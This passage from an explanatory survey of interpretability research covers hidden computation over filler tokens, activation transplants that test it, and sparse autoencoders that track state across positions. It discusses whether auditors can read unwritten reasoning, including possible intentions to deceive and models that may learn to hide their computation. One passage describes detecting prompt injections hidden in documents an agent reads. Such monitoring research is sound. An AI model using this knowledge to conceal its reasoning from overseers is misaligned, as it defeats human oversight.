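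Rofin and colleagues then trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models are known to represent the board internally, including squares that do not affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared signals were both positive. Probes could recover these squares, but less accurately than squares that did affect the next legal moves.

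In small models trained on children's stories, ordinary training gave a loss of 2.53 and myopic training 3.29. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although the story models were much smaller, so model size can't alone determine the gap. The datasets and length of training also differed, and neither study isolates the cause. Myopic training barely harmed grammatical features such as parts of speech. Pre-caching seemed to help with higher-level properties, such as how far into the story a token was.

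Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the researchers used an approximation. They took the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, switched off one feature at position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the resulting change in the model's prediction of token $j$. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

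is high if the feature mostly affects later predictions and low if it mostly affects the next one. Features at both extremes were more often about code or the formal structure of text.

Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains look-ahead, in which case features with a high $Q$ should contribute most to it. They trained a linear map to predict a token up to five places further ahead from the activations at one position, then checked which features pointed in directions that the map used. The correlation with $Q$ was negative at every distance, so pre-cached features contributed less to look-ahead than direct ones did. The researchers regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

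It is good evidence about look-ahead, but models can also store information for other uses. For example, a feature recording that the previous token was "A" doesn't indicate which token comes next or five places later, yet the rest of the computation depends on it. The linear map could easily miss such a feature. $Q$ also describes only the finished model, not the training signals that produced the feature.

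### Computation over text that says nothing

Breadcrumbs are hard to rule out in ordinary text, because almost any feature might help predict some next word. They are easier to rule out with filler tokens, such as a run of dots or a count from 1 to 100, which an experimenter puts between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, so its text contains nothing about the problem. Any question-specific help it gives must travel along the cached path. Because of the layer limit, filler can't lengthen the longest chain of unwritten steps, but it gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel.

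*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to use them on suitable tasks with special training. By December 2025, many frontier models benefited without such training, according to Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). For example, filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

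Wu and colleagues had already connected filler with pre-caching. They trained GPT-2 models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The longer padding improved the ordinary model but cut the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Their explanation is that the ordinary model used the extra zeros as places to compute, while training did not reward the myopic model for doing so, and it had more trouble locating the relevant digits in a longer input.

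Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what large models compute over filler. They used DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Each model uses fewer than 40 billion of its parameters for any one token. Both models' weights are public, so the researchers could read and edit the internal values. Each question required at least one intermediate value that the prompt did not state. The researchers instructed the models to answer at once, without explanation, and gave them five worked examples of filler followed by an answer.

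| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the value of 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

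The figures are accuracy without filler and with it. For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model recalled at least three times out of four when asked directly. For two-fact addition, they used only atomic numbers up to 100. DeepSeek V3 gained little on two-fact addition because the counting filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right but also turned a smaller share from right to wrong. Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations.

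Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler. On one-fact addition, scrambled sequences of numbers or letters scored about ten points lower. Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, levelled off and eventually fell. Filler before the question had no effect, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, since a position cannot attend to later text.

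The effect varies with the model and the task. In Greenblatt's tests, 100 counting tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 16.7% to 18.0%, a difference well within chance, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. Brauer and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 480B, which improved slightly on letter positions but not on addition.

### The route from question to answer

The researchers first measured attention at the position where DeepSeek V3 forms its answer. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of it went to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler between the question and the answer, it fell to 3% or 4% in that layer, while attention to the filler was 13% for ten dots and 18% for 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another. Information could therefore pass from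 the question to the filler and then to the answer, and this route could largely replace the direct one.

To find out what the filler positions contained, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and position, kept only number tokens, and counted how often the top one matched a true intermediate value. For two-fact addition with ten dots, they looked at the 244 of 1,000 questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. The first addend was clearest in layer 50 at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it was the top number in 78.7% of cases. The second was clearest in layer 51 at one of the dots, where it was the top number in 57.8% of cases. The sum was clearest later in the sequence and higher in the network, in layer 59 at the position where the model gives its answer, where it was the top number in 88.5% of cases.

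When the model answered wrongly, both addends were usually still present but the sum was missing. Across both models, the sum was 10 to 16 times as likely to be among the top two numbers when the answer was correct. In DeepSeek V3, both addends were in the top two for 34% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, probably because the sum no longer took one of the two places. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

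The absence of the correct sum is the less surprising half of that finding, because in the last layers at the answer position the logit lens reads something close to the model's output. The presence of the addends is more informative, since it places the mistake in a later step. The pattern does not hold for every task. On questions about capital cities, the city's name was less often recoverable when the answer was wrong, so in some of those cases the model failed to retrieve the fact.

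The systems of equations require a longer sequence of values. In one example, the model must compute 2 × 50 = 100, 100 − 21 = 79, 2 × 79 = 158 and 158 − 29 = 129. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed these values in a single pass at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order by depth but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The computation with filler thus looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like written reasoning with the words removed. That comparison rests on heatmaps for a single task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the two algorithms are distinct.

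A stored addend can't be a breadcrumb in the usual sense, because the atomic number of tungsten doesn't help predict that the next token is another dot. But it isn't necessarily the result of pre-caching either. The weights that look up atomic numbers are the same at every position, so they may do the lookup at the dots simply because attention has moved information from the question there. That would be an example of the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe, and it would fit the resemblance to a single pass. Brauer and colleagues studied finished models, so their experiments can't determine which training signal was responsible.

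### Moving cached filler from one question to another

The information a logit lens reveals could be a by-product that the model never uses. The researchers tested this by transplanting parts of the cache, a form of activation patching.

They began with pairs of one-fact questions that shared the number to be added but differed in the fact. Suppose that the target question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the donor question asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 62, which is 97. The procedure has four steps:

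1. Run the model on both prompts, each with the same filler, and save both caches.
2. In the target's cache, replace the keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with those from the donor. The entries for the target's question stay as they were.
3. Let the model produce the next token.
4. Find where the donor's answer, 97, ranks among all the tokens the model might produce next.

Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. The model output the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The dots were identical in both prompts, so the effect had to come from the keys and values stored at the dots.

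The next experiment tested a value that the model has to compute rather than recall. Brauer and colleagues used 409 pairs of equation systems whose final question involved the same arithmetic but a different middle value, such as the 79 above. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most changes were to some other number, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced it.

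The last transplants tested whether the position of each value matters. The test used 405 pairs of two-fact questions that shared the second element but not the first. Each question had 50 dots and a few tokens of surrounding text, which made 53 filler positions. The researchers labelled a position as holding the first addend if the logit lens ranked that number first in more than 15% of examples in at least one layer, and twelve positions met this threshold.

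| Entries replaced | Positions | Places the donor's answer rose | Donor's answer given outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filler | 53 | 70 (from 88 to 18) | 7.4% |
| Where the first addend was readable | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
| All other filler | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

The 12 positions produced 93% of the shift in rank. For the second addend, 16 positions produced 85%. The effects of transplanting separate groups of positions need not add up to the effect of transplanting them all together, because the effect of a transplant is not proportional to the number of positions it changes.

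These results are strong evidence that the positions where the lens could read an addend are the ones the model relied on. But the 93% is a measure of rank, and moving up a few places near the top of a list can take a much larger change in probability than moving up dozens of places further down. By the stricter measure of how often the model gave the donor's answer, replacing the 12 positions had about 60% of the effect of replacing the whole filler. Even replacing all the filler usually did not make the model give the donor's answer. The target's question was still in the cache, so the model could have taken the original fact from there, though the experiment does not show how often it did.

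### When filler helps for another reason

A gain in accuracy does not by itself prove that a model is working on the question at the filler positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and Fibonacci numbers, on 13 frontier models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The results depended heavily on the filler and the prompt. In four-digit multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no worked examples helped it most when there were five or ten. Filler made of words cut another Qwen model's accuracy from around 90% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

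Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler positions of Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them. The filler still helped in multiplication without worked examples. Those positions couldn't read the numbers, so they can't have been doing any of the multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of the later tokens.

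On a task of counting the variables in a piece of code, researchers patched activations from a run with animal names, which helped a lot, into a run with Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. Patching the first 30 or so of the 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while patching from layer 70 upwards made the model worse. They note that activations in early layers may steer the later computation without containing any partial result.

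This does not contradict the transplants, which moved question-specific information and used other models and tasks. But it means that filler can help in more than one way, so a claim of hidden reasoning requires an intervention on the filler positions as well as a higher score. Greenblatt's gains for closed models may have either explanation, since outsiders can't inspect those models' activations.

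### Decoding the filler without knowing the answer

To use the heatmaps, the researchers had to know which numbers to look for. An auditor trying to find out what a model is computing usually does not know this, so Brauer and colleagues built a pipeline that needs no labelled examples or training.

It starts by saving the residual stream at every layer and filler position. The logit lens then gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, at each position and in each layer from 30 to 60. Some tokens score highly regardless of the question, such as punctuation and the word "filler", so the pipeline subtracts the average over all examples. For token $w$ in example $e$, the total score is

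$$S_e(w) = \sum_{\ell,\,p} \left[ P_e(w \mid \ell, p) - \overline{P}(w \mid \ell, p) \right],$$

where $\ell$ runs over layers, $p$ over filler positions and $\overline{P}$ is the average probability. To save space, the pipeline keeps only the 30 highest-scoring tokens from each combination of layer and position. The 50 tokens with the highest totals go to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acts as a judge. The judge does not see the question or the answer. Its instructions ask it what number, pair of numbers or thing the model was thinking about.

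One such list began with the Chinese word for boron and "Neptune", with "93", "5" and "Np", the symbol for neptunium, a little lower. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93, so the judge could infer that the model was adding 5 and 93.

The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the true value was among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both addends had to be in the top two.

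| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

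With Sonnet as the judge, the pipeline recovered the hidden value in 82% to 94% of cases. But a capable judge might have guessed likely answers from the type of task, so the researchers ran three controls. When they gave the judge the token list from a different question, its accuracy dropped to 3.4% or less. When they left only the numbers in the lists for two-fact addition, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4% on DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 73.1% on Kimi K2, about the same as using no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two addends with random numbers, its accuracy fell to 39.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

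Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already on the list and uses the words to decide between them. That fits most of the evidence, but when the true addends were gone from the list, Sonnet still named both of them for DeepSeek V3 in 39.2% of cases, presumably by reading the names of the elements and supplying their atomic numbers itself. Because the question already contains the elements' names, finding "boron" at a dot shows that information from the question reached the filler, but it doesn't show that the model had already retrieved the number 5.

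The equations avoid this problem. Their variables have meaningless names and their numbers are random, so the wording contains no clues, and adding the judge barely improved on the 82.1% that the pipeline achieved without it. When the middle value was not the top number, the top number was usually another step of the same calculation, either the next value (67% of cases) or the final answer (14%). It was unrelated to the problem in only 5% of cases.

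Subtracting the average can help or hurt. With ten dots on DeepSeek V3, it raised Sonnet's accuracy on two-fact addition from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting filler, it made Haiku's top ten guesses include both addends less often, 79.1% of the time instead of 90.6%, because the numbers in the filler pushed up the average for numbers that were also answers.

### How far the decoding reaches

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. This let them check the pipeline's results, but such values are also easier to decode than most reasoning. A plan, a doubt or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any one token. The researchers think a good judge might infer such things from related words on the list, but they did not test this.

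The logit lens also misses anything that the model represents in directions the output matrix doesn't turn into words, or carries in the pattern of attention itself. The researchers repeated the two-fact analysis with a Jacobian lens, which found each value at the same layer and position, with accuracies within two points of the logit lens's. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of the logit lens, but both lenses work through the model's vocabulary and may miss the same information. The transplants are less vulnerable to this criticism because they move the stored keys and values whole, including anything the lenses can't read.

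Most of the internal analysis used copies of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight. In an 8-bit copy of DeepSeek V3, the first addend and the sum were clearest at the same positions as in the 4-bit copy, but the second addend's peak moved by four positions. The experiments gave the models no incentive to hide their computations, so it is an open question whether a model that had learned to do so could still be decoded.

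Unlike the two main models, Kimi K2.5, its maker's later reasoning model, had gone through reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning traces. Brauer and colleagues made it answer without reasoning by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. Filler then raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Both addends were among the top two numbers in 80.6% of correctly answered cases.

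Kimi K2.5 could also produce the filler itself. When instructed not to reason in words, it followed the required format in 71% of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots of its own and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Leaving out the other attempts could bias the comparison, since the questions in the remaining attempts may not have been typical.

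All the tests on Kimi K2.5 were run with its visible reasoning switched off. Only the comparison on DeepSeek V3 examined written steps, and there each value surfaced just before the model wrote it. The experiments do not show whether a reasoning model that is free to write relies less on storing unwritten results or stores them alongside the text.

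## Why does reading features one token at a time miss part of the state?

Decoding the filler tokens worked partly because each hidden value was a single number or name that appeared at one or two positions. Sparse autoencoders can find many other kinds of features, but a standard one reads only one position at a time. If a model spreads part of its state over many positions, the vector at any one of them may hold little or none of it.

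### What the training objective assumes

If $z_t$ is the sparse code that the encoder computes from the activation $x_t$ at position $t$, and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left( \lVert x_t - Dz_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty $R$ grows with the number or size of the active entries, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest entries. Either way, no term in the sum links one position to another, so shuffling the positions would not change the loss.

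Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this precise by treating training as statistical inference. The penalty then plays the part of a prior, the probability of a code before one has seen the activation. Adding up penalties over positions corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda R(z_t)\right).$$

A product of this kind, in which every factor has the same form, describes independent events such as a series of coin flips. The objective therefore assumes that the concepts at each position are drawn independently from one distribution. Lubana and colleagues prove this for four common designs, including those that keep only the largest entries.

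Under this objective, the expected number of active features is therefore about the same at the end of a text as at the beginning. If the dictionary allows too few, neighbouring activations can get different features. Suppose activations near some point vary in 30 directions but the code has only 20 active entries. No fixed set of 20 features can rebuild the whole neighbourhood accurately, so the set has to change from one nearby point to the next, and the code loses the activations' smooth shape.

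The codes for neighbouring tokens can be correlated even though the prior treats them as independent, because the encoder will often give similar activations similar codes. But the loss is the same for a dictionary whose features stay on through a paragraph and one whose features flicker, provided both reconstruct the activations equally well and equally sparsely. One common design, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active features per token in a batch, so it can use more of them at later positions.

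### A state that no single position holds

Suppose that positions a and b each hold 0 or 1, chosen by separate coin flips, and that the state is whether they differ.

| Value at a | Value at b | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same |
| 0 | 1 | different |
| 1 | 0 | different |
| 1 | 1 | same |

The value at position a alone gives no information about the state, which is still equally likely to be "same" or "different". The same is true of b. Together, the two values determine the state, which is one bit of information.

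A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct both positions perfectly with a single feature for the value 1. It would then have no feature for the state, and its loss would not reveal this. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features capture everything a model carries.

The toy is an extreme case. At the other extreme, every position may hold a faint copy of something like a paragraph's topic. Dictionaries that account for the order of the text handle topics much better than they handle the toy.

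### How much activations depend on earlier text

Real activations at different token positions do not look independent. Lubana and colleagues took activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of the vector at one position could be rebuilt as a combination of the vectors before it. With 500 tokens of context, the earlier vectors accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is expected even without any structure, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of an unstructured vector in Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers.

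The researchers also report that activations become denser as a text goes on. They collected activations at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length one and averaged the squared dot products between pairs. If activations spread evenly over $k$ directions, this average is $1/k$, so its inverse estimates the number of directions in use. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

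Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts, but their measure is somewhat indirect evidence of this. If each text used only one of 100 directions, and the direction varied between texts, the estimate would be 100 even though each activation contained a single concept. The rise in the estimate does show that activations vary more between texts at later positions, and that alone conflicts with the assumption of one unchanging distribution.

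Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for dependence across tokens in individual features. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. After a feature activated, they measured how far the residual vector still pointed in its direction some tokens later, on a scale where 1 is the level at activation and 0 is the feature's average level. They compared natural documents with a control made by joining sentences from different documents.

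The signal faded more slowly in the natural documents than in the shuffled control. Since shuffling left each sentence intact, the difference must come from continuity between sentences. Luo and colleagues then tried to improve the reconstruction at one position by adding the feature activations from an earlier one. This removed some of the remaining error when the earlier activations came from the same document, but none when they came from the shuffled control. A standard sparse autoencoder therefore leaves out information that its own feature activations at earlier positions could have supplied.

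### The search for "reasoning features"

If a dictionary mostly captures what is specific to each token, a feature that seems to track a long process may instead track the words that go with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), using features that separate reasoning traces from ordinary text. Their main experiments covered 14 combinations of three models, several layers and two collections of traces. For each combination, they selected the 100 features whose strongest activation in a 64-token passage differed most between the traces and general web text.

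Many of these candidates depended heavily on a few tokens. In 30% to 78% of them, depending on the combination, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the total activation. The researchers then inserted a few of the tokens that activated a feature most, such as three single tokens or one three-token phrase, into text without any reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates, counting weak effects. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, for example, activation rose strongly for 23 of the 100 candidates, moderately or weakly for 22, and hardly at all for 55.

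Ma and colleagues then put the remaining features through a harder test. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and then write counterexamples, which were either text without reasoning that should activate the feature or paraphrases of reasoning that should not. They judged none of the 248 features examined this way to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on the formal phrasing of a problem statement.

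Ma and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every entry of the code and sets anything smaller to zero, a cue of strength 1 in a single direction, such as the word "wait", survives as 0.8. A pattern with the same norm spread evenly over 100 directions has a strength of only 0.1 in each, so the penalty removes it entirely. This explanation doesn't involve time, so the experiment is not a direct test of the independence assumption.

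The method may also have favoured features that detect particular words. Choosing features by their single strongest activation selects for those that spike at one token, and features that build up slowly have little chance to do so in passages of 64 tokens. The counterexample test would also reject a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly, along with one that tracked only "wait". Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen in this way, and say that information about reasoning may be spread across many features.

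### Splitting each activation into a predictable part and a new part

Lubana and colleagues responded to the dependence they had measured with a new method, Temporal Feature Analysis. It writes each activation as

$$x_t \approx D\,(p_t + n_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the part that earlier activations predict and $n_t$ is what the current token adds. An attention module computes $p_t$ by comparing the current activation with the earlier ones and combining those that match. A standard sparse encoder computes $n_t$ from whatever $p_t$ has left unexplained. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on $n_t$ alone, so only the new part has to be sparse and independent over time.

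They trained it on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B over a billion tokens. On stories, its normalised error was 0.139, against 0.152 for the best standard autoencoder. On web text and code, its error was within 0.003 of the best. The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the rebuilt vector's length but explained only 11% to 17% of its variance, while the new part explained about 65%, so the predictable part is large but changes slowly.

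To test whether that component follows a text's content, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories made up of distinct events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens belonged to the same event. Standard autoencoders' codes showed little of this similarity and tended to group tokens by which word they were.

Another test used a structure that the model could only have learned from the prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary words to the points of a small network, then listed the words in the order of a 500-step random walk through the network. The predictable codes arranged themselves in the shape of the network. When the researchers replaced the code at the last token with the code for another point, the model's next-word predictions shifted to match the new point's position in the network for four of the nine points. No other dictionary allowed such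 an edit.

Temporal Feature Analysis suits state that can largely be inferred from the earlier text, such as the current event or the speaker in a dialogue. It might also work on the toy example, because the attention module could copy the value at a and leave a remainder at b only when the two values differ. But the new part can reconstruct b without the attention module, so training does little to push the module to copy the value.

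The predictable part is also hard to read because it has no sparsity limit. About 2,000 dictionary entries contribute to it, though they vary in only 20 to 30 effective directions, so a researcher can inspect its geometry but doesn't get a short list of named features. Training can fail too. On Llama models, the new part often accounted for most of the reconstruction until the researchers changed its sparsity rule, and in one deep layer it still did afterward.

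### Rewarding features that stay on

A smaller change keeps the encoder and alters only the training. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that language has high-level content, which stays nearly constant through a passage, and low-level content, such as grammar, which changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train them to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The other 80% reconstruct what remains.

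The method then adds a contrastive loss. Let $h_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code at position $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two codes. One half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two positions. The loss falls when a token's high-level code resembles that of the token before it more than it resembles codes from the other texts in the batch. The comparison with other texts stops the features from settling on one constant value everywhere.

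Bhalla and colleagues trained these dictionaries on the same two models that Luo and colleagues later used. The dictionaries' reconstruction was nearly as good as that of standard ones. Simple classifiers were then tested on exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and university subjects. They identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better with these dictionaries' codes than with standard ones. They identified parts of speech about equally well with both.

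The results depend on which tokens are compared. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 points on the Pythia model. Accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10 points, and accuracy on the subject hardly changed.

The method assumes that important content stays constant. It would work well for a persona or the language of a text. But running totals and the current step of a proof change as the text advances, so the loss would push them out of the high-level group. The method also can't represent the toy state, because the encoder at b sees only b.

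The division into high-level and low-level features may not be reliable. Bhalla and colleagues found that high-level features changed more smoothly over time than low-level ones on both models. Luo and colleagues trained their own version on Pythia and found the opposite using the same measure. They also found no clear difference in how long the two groups' signals persisted.

### A learned timescale for each feature

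Persistent sparse autoencoders, which Luo and colleagues propose, let training decide how long each feature should last. At every position, a standard encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j$ for feature $j$. The dictionary adds this to a running state $h_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from $h$, not from $a$. Training learns a separate $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 for each of 16,384 features, and raises it if carrying the feature forward helps rebuild later activations. A contribution fades by half after about seven tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and after about 69 when $\lambda_j = 0.99$.

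Most features were fast, and a few were slow. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard dictionaries. Fast features were easier to describe from the passages that activated them and fired more often at nouns, while slow ones fired more often at punctuation and conjunctions. A classifier using only the slowest features could follow changes of subject in spliced exam questions almost as well as one using features chosen with subject labels.

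The researchers also tried the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They gave Gemma 2 2B records of another model's work as an agent. They trained a simple classifier at the end of the untrusted text to detect an injection, then applied it, without retraining, up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance when it used fast features or standard dictionaries, but it kept a clearer signal when it used the slow features' states.

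Part of this advantage comes from the tool. The dictionary's running state carries earlier activations forward whether or not the language model does, so a signal that lasts 350 tokens might exist only in the dictionary. Luo and colleagues think that carried-over state and fresh activation of the same features both contribute. They also edited the model's activation at the end of a question asking whether an injection had occurred. Pushing it along directions built from slow features changed the answer more, and more consistently, than using directions from standard dictionaries. This shows that the model can use those directions, but not that it had stored information about the injection along them for hundreds of tokens.

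Each feature carries only its own past, so no feature can represent a relation between two others. In the toy, if a comes immediately before b and the feature for the value 1 has $\lambda = 0.5$, that feature's state at b is 0 if both values are 0, 0.25 if only a is 1, 0.5 if only b is 1, and 0.75 if both are. The state distinguishes all four cases, but a and b differ in the two middle ones, and a feature that turns on above a single threshold can't pick out only those two.

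This method adds about 16,000 parameters to a standard dictionary, while the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion at the same dictionary size, by Luo and colleagues' count. In their comparison, the smaller model also reconstructed activations more accurately.

### Averaging over a whole turn

Instead of modelling change over time, one can remove it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the residual vectors over one turn of a conversation,

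$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t,$$

and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder to rebuild $\bar{x}$. Details of single words tend to cancel out, and whatever is present throughout the turn remains. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a public set of chat transcripts. The 266 million tokens in the training data gave about 1.6 million averages.

The new dictionary rebuilt averages with a normalised error of 0.097, against 0.355 for a standard dictionary given the same averages. It is useless for single tokens, where its error was 1.799, worse than outputting zero every time. Der and colleagues then had a language model judge how well the descriptions of the active features matched each turn:

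| Test | Turn-averaged | Per token, strongest activation | Per token, summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right text out of ten | 73.9% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Comparisons won on completeness | 87.9% | 67.0% | 60.2% |

Per-token features identify a text by its unusual details, while turn-averaged features describe its topic, style and purpose more fully. In one example the researchers chose to illustrate the contrast, an answer stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the per-token dictionary had active features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

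How Der and colleagues labelled the features may explain some of the turn-averaged features' lead on completeness. They gave a language model whole turns to describe each turn-averaged feature, but texts with individual tokens marked to describe each per-token feature. Labels written from marked tokens are more likely to mention words than the character of a response.

Averaging across positions can detect any state that leaves a trace at most of them, even if the trace is too faint to detect at any single position, but it works poorly on the toy example. If both positions store their values in the same direction, the average is 0, ½ or 1, and the values differ exactly when it is ½. The average still shows whether they differ, but a single threshold on it gets at most three of the four cases right. In a turn of 200 tokens, the two positions would also make up only 1% of the average, so training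 would be unlikely to produce a feature for them. If the task were to tell which of the two positions held the 1, the average would be ½ either way and could not distinguish the two cases.

### Does attention bring the state to one place anyway?

Reading single positions is probably often enough, because the network computes the next token's probabilities from the residual stream at the current position. Anything that affects that token must therefore have reached this position by the last layer. If a token after a and b depends on whether they differ, attention heads must bring information about both values forward, and the network must work out the answer at the current position or at one on the way. Reading that position in the right layer can reveal the state without a special dictionary. In the filler experiments, the two addends were readable at different positions, but their sum was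 clearest at the position of the answer.

Models also seem to collect information at certain tokens before they use it. Der and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the residual vector at a full stop summarizes the sentence, and Geva and colleagues, who found that models gather facts about a person at the last token of the name. The slow features that fire at punctuation and conjunctions fit this pattern.

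Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) give weaker evidence for the same point in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model often writes "wait" when it reconsiders. They read its features at the last token before "wait" and ranked them by estimated effect on the probability of that word. Adding some of these features to the residual stream changed how the reasoning continued. Depending on the feature, the model started over, expressed uncertainty or went straight to a conclusion.

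That is evidence that one position holds features linked to the next stretch of reasoning. But Troitskii and colleagues added each feature at every new token as well as at the last one before "wait", so the experiment does not show that the state at one position was enough to redirect the trace. The sample continuations came from a single problem. In a test of four features on 100 math problems, three left accuracy near the 81% baseline and one lowered it to 61%.

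For state that changes slowly, the best evidence that reading single positions can work comes from temporal sparse autoencoders. They use neighbouring tokens only in training. The trained encoder reads one activation at a time, yet it recovers the subject of a question much better than a standard dictionary does, so the individual vectors must already contain the subject. Earlier activations explain up to 80% of the variance at a position, which suggests the same. In these cases, the standard dictionary misses the state because of its training objective, and a better objective can fix this without reading several positions at once.

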